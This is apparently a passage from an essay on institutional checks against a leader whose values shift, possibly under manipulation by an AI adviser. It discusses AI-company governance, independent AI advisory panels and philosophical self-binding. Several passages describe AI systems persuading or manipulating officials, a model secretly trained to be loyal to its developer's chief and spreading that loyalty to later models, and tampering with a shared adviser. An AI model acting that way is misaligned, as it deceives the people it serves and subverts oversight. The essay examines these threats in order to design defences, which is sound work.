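The chief executive of an AI company can also change its purpose, and the person who approves the change may then be a public official. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. In 2024, it proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of its commercial business.

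Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI meant humanity. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened a review in October 2024, hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser, and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. After they intervened, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control of a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Jennings negotiated conditions for several more months, and in October 2025 she said she did not object to the recapitalization.

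OpenAI agreed that the nonprofit alone would appoint the company's directors and could remove them. On safety and security questions, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair can't sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings.

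Jennings and Bonta changed the proposal in ways that simply approving or rejecting it could not have. They compared the plan with OpenAI's recorded mission, as in the baseline approach to a trigger, and bargained over the difference. They didn't need to decide whether OpenAI's leaders had learned that the old structure was unworkable or had been drawn by the money. The review took more than a year, but OpenAI didn't have to stop its other work.

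It is less clear how much independent approval the new structure will provide. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the for-profit business. OpenAI promised that within a year at least two of the nonprofit's directors would not sit on the company's board, but all the others could sit on both, where they would be checking decisions they had helped to make. The Delaware Department of Justice also secured advance notice of significant changes in governance. This gives the attorney general time to object, but she would still need legal grounds to stop a change.

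### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, changed its safety policy in February 2026 without needing any public official's approval. The company had described earlier versions as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that this implied the company would pause if it couldn't provide those safeguards. The new version dropped that commitment but kept the protections already in place.

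Anthropic's stated reason was that a company that paused alone would let less careful competitors set the pace. One executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic may have learned this from more than two years of experience, may have been rationalising commercial pressure, or some of each. Outsiders can't tell which by examining the argument, because it would be the same in every case.

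Since the policy's first version in 2023, Anthropic's board has had to approve changes to it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group that has no financial stake in the company and elects some of its directors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) keeps this rule and specifies that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, propose the changes. Removing the pledge therefore required the board's approval, but the board only had to consult the trust.

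The trust has more power over some individual decisions. The company must publish regular reports on the risks of its models, which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve. If a decision to go ahead rests largely on the argument that competitors' models already pose similar risks, both the board and the trust must approve the report. But the board could remove this requirement by amending the policy, and would only have to consult the trust first. A leader's ratifiers should have to approve changes to their own powers, because otherwise the leader can remove the need for their approval.

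Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and a footnote in the old policy let the company relax its safeguards if competitors did not match them. They think admitting this is better than leaving in place a promise that the company would not honour. They also think the change damaged trust, since many people had taken the pledge as binding and Anthropic had not corrected them. Their suggested improvements include requiring board approval before the company deploys any model above a certain level of capability.

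Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has a highly capable model, has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and can't yet make a strong case that the risk is contained. The promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so whether it applies depends on the company's own beliefs. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July, less than five months after version 3.0. Frequent revision may be sensible in a fast-moving field, but it makes the policy a poor baseline for noticing gradual changes in what the company is willing to do.

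### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer of Grok) signed an accord that would bring in outside scrutiny. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary. It has four layers: technical controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the company's board. The accord fits on one page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

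The board committee would receive reports from both the internal team and the auditor, so the chief executive wouldn't be its only source of information. It would also have to make sure the company fixed the problems they found. However, the accord doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one.

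The companies had not completed these arrangements when they met administration officials on 3 December 2026. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by the end of January.

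Even when complete, the four layers would not give anyone a vote on a change in the company's aims. The auditor would check whether the company's safety controls work, and might notice if someone had tampered with a model that the chief executive consults. But a chief executive who came to believe that speed mattered more than caution could redirect the company while every control passed its audit, unless the board intervened under its ordinary powers.

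### When everyone consults the same AI

A wider body protects against a manipulated leader only if the manipulator has not also influenced its members. Cabinet ministers may use the same AI system as the head of government, perhaps because the government has bought it for all of them.

Choosing unusual or sceptical members may not help much. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems out-persuaded humans on all ten policy issues tested, and by a statistically significant margin in 45 of 49 demographic, political and psychological groups. The AI's lead was 8.7 points among people whose initial view was relatively unfavourable to the stance being argued and 3.7 points among those more favourable to it, though the second group had less room to move. Ministers with expert staff might be harder to persuade.

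Suppose the adviser's arguments raise each member's chance of passing a bad order from 30 to 60 per cent. A five-member body voting by majority then passes it 68 per cent of the time, and an eleven-member body 75 per cent. The jury theorem reverses again, but this time the larger body is more likely to pass a bad order. Opponents of a sound change could use AI in the same way to turn the ratifiers against it.

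Someone who tampers with a system that the members share could get a bad order approved without persuading each member separately. If the system always recommends the order, and members adopt its verdict half the time and judge well the rest of the time, a bad order has a 58 per cent chance of passing. Without the tampering, the chance would be much lower. Giving members advice from other developers' systems could help, provided that those systems don't share the same fault.

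Ratifiers who are short of time might even send AI agents to deliberate for them. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea in 5,947 discussions, in which agents representing different simulated people divided a budget between four priorities. The researchers measured each agent's influence by how close the final budget came to the one its person had wanted. Agents had more influence if they were instructed to write longer messages or to be less cooperative, and if they spoke later. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those running on Mistral Large the least.

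A panel that gave each member one agent would therefore not give each member an equal say. The agents might also agree too easily. Anthis and colleagues ran another 1,000 discussions in which agents drafted a policy in words instead of dividing a budget, and every discussion ended at the earliest permitted round because the agents already agreed. The researchers also cite earlier work in which agents with assigned political positions drifted during debates towards the underlying model's default positions, so five agents that share a model could in effect cast a single vote.

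In the same project, 746 people revised their policy views more when they took part in the discussion than when an agent represented them, and most preferred taking part. This doesn't show that their revised views were better, but a ratifier who never hears the leader's argument has little chance to learn from it or find its flaws. An agent could summarise documents for a busy minister, who would still attend and vote in person.

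The public is even harder to protect than a cabinet, because a government can ask twelve ministers to form a view before consulting a chatbot but can't realistically ask this of millions of voters before a referendum. A long campaign gives critics time to expose false figures, but it also lets a persuasive chatbot talk to the same voter many times.

AI systems lost their lead over coached debaters when researchers limited them to human length and speed, so a small body could set a page limit for submissions and have officials check every figure before the vote. The AI would still be as persuasive as a very good debater. Members could also declare which AI systems they had consulted about the order. If four of the five had consulted the leader's AI adviser, a four-to-one vote in favour would be weak evidence that the order was sound.

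## Advisory AIs from different developers

If the ratifiers have all consulted the head of government's AI adviser, they can add little to what it told her. They could instead ask AI systems to review the budget order, choosing ones that were made by other companies and played no part in changing her mind. These systems have no vote, so they help only if the ratifiers read their answers and follow them up.

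### How the procedure would work

When the head of government signs the order, an official who doesn't answer to her, such as the clerk of the parliamentary budget committee, writes the question for the advisory AIs. A leader who writes her own question can often get the answer she wants. President Lee's opponents accused him of doing this with Gemini. The clerk might ask whether the figures behind the order are right, what the strongest arguments for and against it are, and what each AI would recommend.

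The clerk chooses three AI systems from different developers and sends each the same question, the order and the official statistics. If the head of government chose the systems, she could try several and keep the ones whose answers supported her. The systems don't receive her three weeks of conversations, so her arguments there can't influence their answers. The finance minister would form a view before hearing her case for the same reason. The systems also don't receive one another's answers, so the first can't influence the rest.

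The three systems' answers go to the leader and the ratifiers at the same time, so she cannot suppress one. If the systems disagree about a fact, officials look it up. If they disagree about the recommendation, the ratifiers must, before voting, hold a hearing on the point where the answers diverge. Even if all three agree, the ratifiers still have to reach their own judgement.

A system with the official statistics could expose the false figures in the second history within minutes, even if it came from the same developer. A new conversation with the same model would do nearly as well if the fault lay in the instructions someone had given her adviser, or in the way a long conversation had developed. Using different developers helps when the fault is in the model itself, because someone tampered with its training or because every copy has the same blind spot.

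### Protection against a corrupt supplier

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues for using several suppliers to guard against a different danger, a coup by the head of an AI company. He could secretly train a model to be loyal to him and have it build the same loyalty into later models, and testers might not notice. The report therefore recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, so that no single provider could carry out a coup by subverting its own products. If several developers are about equally advanced, their systems can also monitor each other.

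Forethought adds that using several providers gives little protection if they all rely on AI from one project, because that project could subvert them all. A government that hired three advisers from three firms would have to check whose model each firm was using. Forethought also suggests recording a digital fingerprint of each model as soon as its training ends and checking it regularly. A changed fingerprint would show that someone had altered the model, but the check wouldn't detect a loyalty that the developer had trained in from the start.

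In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, favoured ensuring that the legislature, the courts and investigative journalists can use the most advanced AI systems, as well as the executive. She expects events to move so fast that people in these roles will need AI to work out what deserves their attention. If only the head of government had a capable AI adviser, the people whose approval she needs might be unable to check the adviser's claims.

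Both sources discuss people who seize or gradually accumulate power, not a leader whose values have changed. Their reasoning also applies to tampering, since an AI adviser secretly loyal to someone else could have misled the head of government. It applies less well to ordinary mistakes. A coup fails if enough of the army's machines don't take part, even if they make other mistakes, but an advisory panel helps only if at least one of its systems finds the flaw in the argument. Systems from different companies may all miss it.

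### What three similar advisers are worth

Suppose that *n* advisers each estimate the same quantity, such as the number of deaths that closing a hospital ward would cause. Their errors have the same variance, σ², which measures how widely they spread around zero. If the errors are independent, some are too high and others too low, and the average of the estimates has an error variance of only σ²/*n*. If each pair of errors has a correlation of *r*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the variance of the average is

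σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*.

That is the variance we would get from

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent advisers. With three advisers and a correlation of 0.77, which is the highest average in the studies described below, the result is 3/2.54, or about 1.2.

| Correlation between errors | Value of 3 advisers | Value of 10 advisers | Most that any number can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 10.0 | No limit |
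| 0.21 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| 0.56 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The last column is 1/*r*. At a correlation of 0.77, a thousand advisers would still be worth less than one and a half independent ones. The formula describes averages of numerical estimates, so it doesn't predict exactly how often a majority vote will be right. A system that is nearly always right is still worth consulting, even if a second and third add very little.

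### Different companies, similar mistakes

The figure of 0.77 comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026). Spiro gave three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 568 forecasting questions that had already been resolved. Each model estimated the probability of each event, and Spiro subtracted the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) to get the error. The errors of any two models had a correlation between 0.74 and 0.82. For human forecasters, Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3.

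The 0.77 figure overstates how far the models share mistakes. Three perfect forecasters working independently would all give a coin toss a 50 per cent chance of heads, so their errors would match exactly. Some of the 0.77 must therefore come from events that nobody could have predicted. The models (GPT-4o, a version of Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) are also several generations old.

Questions with a fixed answer avoid the first problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used two large collections of multiple-choice results. In one, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. In the other, 349 openly available models had answered 12,032 questions, and the equivalent figures were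 42 and 13 per cent. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people working separately would also choose the same wrong answer more often than chance.

Other things being equal, sharing a developer raised the rate at which models agreed on wrong answers by about 2 percentage points among the 71 models and about 7 among the 349. In both collections, more accurate models agreed more often on their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend using a measure that subtracts the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy. A government that buys the three best systems is therefore likely to buy three that fail on the same questions.

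Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge other models' free-text answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. A large Qwen model marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67 per cent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored ten points higher on a version of the test with a key. If ratifiers asked a fourth AI to pick the best of three memos, it might pick the one with mistakes it would make itself.

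Models can make the same mistakes, so a majority vote among them can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. A majority vote of all 15 got 84.3 per cent right, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5 per cent. The models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

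The vote gave every model equal weight, including one that was right only 58 per cent of the time. It still did about ten points better than the average model, which matters to ratifiers who don't know in advance which model is best. Manrique and colleagues also report that at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, and conclude that the group "knows" the answer but can't find it by voting. That figure means little, because at least one of 15 people guessing at random among four options would be right 98.7 per cent of the time.

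Unanimous answers were more informative. All 15 models were right on 95 questions and all were wrong on 5, so a unanimous answer was right at least 95 per cent of the time. Unanimous agreement is therefore evidence on a question of law or fact, though many of the 95 questions were probably easy.

### Adding an adviser that fails differently

AI developers often use panels of models to grade other models' answers, and studies of these panels give more recent estimates of the correlation. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine models from seven families were equivalent to between 2.0 and 2.5 independent judges, and that the panel did not meaningfully outperform its best member.

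Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a lower correlation among small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They made ten judges by giving each of five models two kinds of instructions, and had each judge pick the better of two answers. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. But the judges were right only about 63 per cent of the time.

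The most capable models made less independent errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three developers, were each right on 91 to 93 per cent of 400 pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. By the formula, the three together were worth 1.4 independent judges. Across all six advanced models in the study, errors were about as correlated between models from different companies (0.42) as between Google models (0.40). Some of these shared errors could be mistakes in the answer key, since accurate judges would all disagree with a wrong answer.

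On 300 pairs from a dataset about the safety of AI answers, the same three models were right 71 per cent of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 68 per cent of the time. Voting can lower accuracy when the judges tend to be wrong on the same questions. Deciding which answer is safer is closer to a value judgement than most of the other tests, and the models were much less accurate at it.

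Mixing strong and weak models made the panel's judgments more independent. Errors by an advanced model and an open-weight one had a correlation of only 0.07, and adding five open-weight judges to six advanced ones raised the panel's equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the larger panel's vote was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for the three advanced models from different developers. A weak adviser's dissent can be worth reading, but its vote should count for less than a strong adviser's.

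A human expert may be as accurate as an AI adviser but make different errors. Suppose three AI advisers have a correlation of 0.77 with one another, and each has a correlation of 0.2 with an equally accurate economist. With the correlation averaged over all pairs, the four are equivalent to about 1.6 independent advisers. If the fourth were another AI like the first three, they would be equivalent to only 1.2. The 0.2 is an assumption and may be too low. Spiro found that before ChatGPT appeared, human forecasters already tended to be biased on the same topics as the models, although this comparison covered only five topic areas. An economist who had consulted one of the three systems before answering would add even less.

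### Agreement on moral questions

The central question in the budget order is how much people not yet born should count, and there is no verified answer to check the models against. Researchers can measure whether models agree on a moral question, but not how much of that agreement is shared error, so they can't apply the formula. The evidence on whether models agree is mixed.

In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) asked people and models to judge 500 short moral cases, such as whether an excuse for breaking a duty was reasonable. The three people who judged each case agreed with one another 88 per cent of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 did so 91 per cent of the time.

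The gap was wider for the reasons they gave. In the cases about everyday morality, those who judged an act wrong chose their reasons from a list of ten principles, including harm, justice and keeping promises. On a scale where 1 means identical choices, the overlap in reasons was 0.69 among models, 0.42 among people, and 0.35 between models and people. Three advisers could therefore give the ratifiers the same recommendation for the same reasons, and all leave out a consideration that an ordinary person would have raised. The ratifiers would read the models' stated reasons, even though those may not be what produced the models' answers.

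Models disagree more when a case is disputed. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) put 100 scenarios to models from five developers, two of them Chinese. All five gave the same verdict on 79. On the other 21, agreement was close to chance, partly because they were selected for disagreement. Moral philosophers already dispute many of the 21. Rewording a scenario without changing its meaning rarely changed a model's verdict, but Madur didn't test wording that favoured one side, which a leader who writes the question could use.

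In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that set one legitimate value against another and gave them to 12 models from four developers. Responses diverged substantially across most of the models in more than 70,000 cases. Claude models tended to prioritize ethical responsibility, Gemini models to prioritize emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok to prioritize efficiency. Because the researchers built the requests to force a conflict between values, the rate of disagreement doesn't show how often models would disagree about real decisions.

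Smaller or older studies are divided in the same way. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) found broadly similar judgements on five classic dilemmas across eight developers, and *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that more capable models had more similar preferences. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from different developers weighted moral considerations differently, but calls its results preliminary because it used few questions and responses.

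The budget order involves a conflict between two legitimate values, so the three advisers might well disagree. But they might disagree only because their developers trained them differently, so the ratifiers would need to ask each system what its recommendation depends on. If one recommends against the order because the forecasts may be wrong, officials can check the forecasts. If another does so because it gives priority to people who are already ill, the ratifiers have to decide for themselves whether those people should come first.

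Similarity also matters when the clerk asks for objections in prose. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared models' replies to 100 open-ended requests and found that different companies' models often produced very similar text. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) disputes this evidence because replies to the same request resemble each other even when their ideas differ. Between 20 and 32 per cent of pairs with different ideas still passed the earlier paper's threshold for convergence. The critique leaves open whether the effect is real, but it shows that changing the instructions can make a model's replies more varied. The clerk could therefore ask each system for ten objections of different kinds instead of its best three.

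### What a lone dissenter can reveal

Close agreement between models has one advantage. If sound systems nearly always give the same answer, a corrupted one stands out.

Two aims of the panel conflict, because similar thinking among advisers makes it easier to expose tampering with one of them but harder to catch mistakes that nobody intended. To illustrate the effect on detecting tampering with invented figures, suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that someone tampered with the head of government's adviser, and that a tampered adviser would depart from the outside systems' shared answer 80 per cent of the time. If a sound adviser departs from it 10 per cent of the time, a departure raises the chance of tampering to about 30 per cent. If a sound adviser departs from it 40 per cent of the time, a departure raises the chance only to about 10 per cent.

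Even at 30 per cent, an innocent explanation is more likely. The adviser may disagree with the outside systems because the head of government gave it facts or arguments they never received, and it may be right. The divergence is a reason to examine the model and its instructions, and to put those arguments to the outside systems in a second round, but it doesn't justify rejecting the order.

A manipulator who knows which systems are on the panel can try to deceive all of them. If the three systems search the web, they may all read the same planted report and its false figures. Giving them official statistics reduces this risk, and the clerk could keep the choice of systems secret until they have all answered. A manipulator could also have the head of government's adviser push only conclusions that reliable systems often accept, but that would rule out the strangest orders.

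### Multiple advocacy and devil's advocates

In 1972, the political scientist Alexander George proposed a system for American foreign policy called multiple advocacy. Officials with different views would argue their cases in front of the president, and a neutral "custodian" would manage the debate. The custodian would look for options that nobody was defending, bring in new advisers to defend them, and strengthen the weaker side. George also wanted the president to take part and to allow enough time for argument. One failure he hoped to prevent was a president's dependence on a single channel of information. The head of government was in a similar position during the three weeks.

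The clerk who writes the question resembles George's custodian. AI makes one of George's conditions easier to meet, because an official with an unpopular view can have as much analytical help as a large department. But George's advocates came from departments with their own staff, sources and responsibilities. A defence official and a diplomat might disagree because they had spent years seeing different things, whereas three AI systems given the same papers would be working from the same information and much the same training. The panel would come closer to George's design if the health ministry, the finance ministry and the opposition each used an AI to prepare its own case.

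Another old remedy is to appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against the majority whatever they believe. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared this with real dissent in experiments published in 2001. Groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better ideas than groups with someone playing the role. Hearing a devil's advocate sometimes led people to think of more reasons for what they already believed. An assigned critic still seems better than none. In 1990, the management researcher Charles Schwenk combined the results of earlier experiments and found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than relying on a single expert's recommendation.

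An AI told to attack the order is a devil's advocate, and the ratifiers may discount its objections because it would have attacked any order. The clerk should therefore ask for an open assessment first and request the strongest opposing case afterwards. An AI that opposes the order without being told to is closer to a real dissenter, but it risks nothing by disagreeing. The dissenters in Nemeth's experiments appeared to believe what they said and held to it while the rest of the group disagreed, which may be why people took them seriously. An official who privately objects to the order would probably have more effect than an AI, and an AI could help her prepare.

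### When every system rejects a sound view

The procedure can also block a leader who has learned something. Developers train their systems on much of the same text, which reflects what most people already think far more than what they may come to think later. Company policies also push the systems towards answers that few customers will find offensive. Three advisory AIs could therefore all object to an order based on an unfamiliar moral view because they share the same bias.

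*Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) offers some evidence of this. The researchers asked models and people to state the morals of stories in several languages. The models invoked widely shared values, such as security and benevolence, more often than people did, and rarer or more contested values less often. Their answers also varied less between languages. Yet in every comparison, readers preferred the models' morals to people's. Ratifiers might likewise prefer a smooth statement of conventional opinion to a colleague's awkward argument for something new, though finding the moral of a story is very different from setting a health budget.

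Suppose the head of government's view is sound, but each of the three systems has a 60 per cent chance of advising against it because it is unfamiliar. If the systems judged independently, all three would advise against it 22 per cent of the time. If they always gave the same answer, they would do so 60 per cent of the time. A unanimous rejection would look the same to the ratifiers in both cases, so they could easily count it as three separate opinions even if the systems always gave the same answer and it should count as only one.

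As with a colleague's refusal, the systems' reasons matter more than their verdict, even if they all agree. The clerk should also ask each system for the best argument for the order, since the head of government may have learned something she can't explain well. The rules should still require a vote when every system recommends against the order.

### Influence for the developers

Every government that adopts this procedure gives a few AI companies a regular part in its most disputed decisions. The companies could influence those decisions without bribing or threatening anyone. If one company changed how it trains its model to weigh present against future interests, that could affect advice to several governments at once, and the company might make the change for commercial reasons without thinking about governments.

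The risk is greatest when the order concerns AI. If the head of government had decided that AI systems deserve legal protection, or that companies should stop training more powerful ones, all three developers would have a stake in the answer. Hadshar mentions AI rights as a question on which companies could shape public opinion through biased systems. Buying from competing developers does not protect against bias from an interest they share. For such orders, the clerk could use the systems only to check figures, and could leave recommendations to human advisers with no stake in the companies.

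For other orders, disclosure would reduce the companies' influence. Forethought recommends that developers publish documents describing how they want their models to behave, and report how well the models follow them. Ratifiers could then see whether a recommendation against an order reflected a company's policy. The government could also run one open-weight model on its own computers. The developer couldn't alter that copy after delivery, so officials could ask it the same question a year later to see whether the other systems' advice had changed. If the advice had changed but the question and evidence had not, the ratifiers would have reason to ask the developers why.

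## Whether a leader's earlier values may bind later ones

If the head of government's new budget needs outside approval, her old one stays in force until the new one is approved. This is useful if her adviser manipulated her into the change. But if she has learned that future generations count for more than she used to think, the rule keeps a mistaken budget in place only because she held the mistaken view first. Philosophers have mostly studied this problem through a simpler case, in which one person tries to control what he will do later.

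### A promise to refuse

In *Reasons and Persons*, the British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) imagines a young nineteenth-century Russian socialist who will inherit vast estates in a few years. He intends to give the land to the peasants but knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then asks her to promise that she will refuse consent if he ever changes his mind. If he loses his ideals, he tells her, she should think that he has ceased to exist and that the man asking for her consent is only his "corrupted later self".

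In middle age he has lost his ideals. He asks his wife to revoke the document and tells her he releases her from the promise. She is now in much the same position as a ratifier.

Most people think that someone who has received a promise can always release the person who made it, unless something is clouding his judgement. If you made a friend promise never to give you cigarettes, she can ignore your begging because addiction is clouding your judgement. But the husband is calm and lucid, so on this view he can release his wife from her promise, even though he once told her to ignore him. Parfit compares him to a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later order to the contrary. If the general then orders a retreat, they should retreat.

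That leaves the wife two grounds for refusing. She might take her husband's change of mind as a sign that he can no longer judge well. Or she might believe that the young man she made the promise to is gone, so that nobody can release her, just as nobody could release her from a promise to look after a friend's children once the friend had died. The second ground depends on Parfit's theory that a person's identity over time consists of links such as memory, intention and character. These links vary in strength, and when they are weak we can speak of an earlier and a later self.

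Parfit thinks the wife might plausibly regard herself as still bound, though he doesn't claim that she must refuse. He also thinks that the weaker the links between two stages of a life, the weaker a commitment made at the earlier stage becomes. Parfit (1973) gives an earlier version of the example in *Later selves and moral principles*, where he says his theory makes such beliefs more plausible but doesn't prove them. One could also believe that a later self inherits the commitments of an earlier one, as children might inherit their parents'.

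The theory can also be used against the young man. Parfit finds it plausible that a person can bind only his present self. Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, points out that if the middle-aged man is a different self, the young man has signed away someone else's inheritance. On this reading, the later self has as much authority over his land as the earlier self had over his, and the young man has no right to decide for both just because he came first. Beck adds that the wife will also have changed over twenty years, which weakens her promise.

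The head of government has changed much less than the Russian. After three weeks with her adviser she has the same memories, the same character and most of the same plans. Calling her a new self would be far-fetched, so her colleagues could justify holding her to her old priorities only by arguing that something had clouded her judgement. That brings them back to whether she was manipulated, which they can't determine.

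Korsgaard, in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, replies to Parfit that the source of a change matters more than its size. A person can become very different and remain the same agent if she brought the change about herself, but not if it came wholly from outside, as when a surgeon alters someone's character. This distinction is close to the one between learning and manipulation, and just as difficult to apply. Korsgaard mentions people who change drastically after a tragedy as a hard case. Her account also gives a reason to doubt the old values, because she argues that a belief someone has examined and endorsed is more truly her own than one she absorbed in childhood and never questioned. The head of government may have held her old view of a government's first duty without examining it.

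### Ulysses and the rowers

The Russian at least asked his wife to bind him. The social theorist Jon Elster studied such requests in general in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), named after the episode in the *Odyssey* in which Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens' song without steering towards it. For Elster, self-binding is a technique for people who know they are weak. A person binds himself when he acts now to make a particular later choice more likely by changing something in the outside world, not merely by resolving to be strong.

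In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) says he often asks his graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. They can tell fairly easily, because Ulysses warned them what he would say and they know when the song begins and ends. Schelling's *Ethics, Law, and Self-Command* gives everyday cases with the same structure, such as panicking or going on a spending binge. The person knows beforehand that he will choose differently when the time comes, and would settle the matter in advance if he could. The head of government made no such prediction, and nobody can say when the change in her values began or whether it will pass.

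Elster had also applied his idea to politics, suggesting that voters who elect representatives for a fixed term, with no power to recall them, are protecting themselves against their own impulsiveness. *My Most Regretted Statements* (Elster, 2017) withdraws the suggestion, since no electorate ever bound itself this way. The historian Jens Arup Seip had told him, "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster finds this too stark, but closer to the truth than the view that constitutions are essentially self-binding, and he notes that even Ulysses constrained others when he put wax in his rowers' ears. He had already made the correction in his book *Ulysses Unbound* (2000).

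An approval rule for leaders would also mostly bind people other than those who adopt it. A parliament would normally adopt it for future heads of government. A leader could choose it for herself by signing a request, on her first day, that her colleagues review any sudden change in her priorities. She would then be in the Russian's position, having agreed to the constraint in advance. But her successors would not have agreed to it, nor would the people who might have benefited from the decisions it stops.

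The legal answer to the point about successors is that a state remains the same legal person whenever its government changes. SKEMA's *Ulysses Bound to His Mast* gives the example of France, which in 2026 is still bound by a convention it signed in 1936. This explains how an old commitment can still be valid, but not why people today should want to keep it. A rule that nobody could ever amend would need a much better defence.

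### Patients who ask others to overrule them

Psychiatry uses a version of the Ulysses arrangement called a self-binding directive. A person agrees in advance to involuntary admission or treatment in a future crisis, and cannot revoke the agreement during the kind of crisis it was written for. According to *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, Dutch law explicitly provides for these directives.

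*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) uses a survey sent out by a British charity. Of 932 people who reported a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, 719 (77 per cent) thought it was a good idea for an advance plan to stand even if the person no longer agreed with it during an episode of illness. Another 120 were neutral and 90 were against.

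The researchers analysed written reasons from 565 of the respondents. Of the 463 supporters among them, 89 per cent said that illness distorts their thinking. One described coming out of episodes extremely grateful not to have acted on suicidal plans that had seemed at the time to be true desires.

The 65 opponents gave various reasons, and some gave more than one. About half had practical worries, such as changing their mind while well and forgetting to update the plan. Forty per cent thought that their judgement during an episode could be valid. One of them enjoyed being manic and said it moved life forward in important ways. Forty per cent objected that overruling people takes away their rights or their dignity, including the right to make bad decisions. A few preferred to leave doctors free to respond to the situation at the time. Among the undecided, one person asked how anyone would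 know that a person who wrote a directive had been of sound mind, or had not been befriended for money. The same doubt applies to a leader's old values, since someone could have manipulated her years before she met the AI adviser.

Only 5.6 per cent of the 20,134 people on the charity's mailing list completed a questionnaire, and that figure includes carers. At the start of the question, respondents also read that some people think such a statement is a good idea, which may have encouraged them to agree. Support among all people with bipolar disorder could be quite different.

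Even if the 77 per cent figure is accurate, it gives little support to binding a lucid leader. The supporters were mostly describing something they had been through before and expected to recover from, and they thought the marked change would be clear when it came. The head of government may never return to her old view, so she may never approve of her colleagues' decision to ignore her new one. The opponents' worry about out-of-date plans fits her case better, because if she has learned something, her old priorities are a plan she is still updating.

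### Whether suddenness is a bad sign

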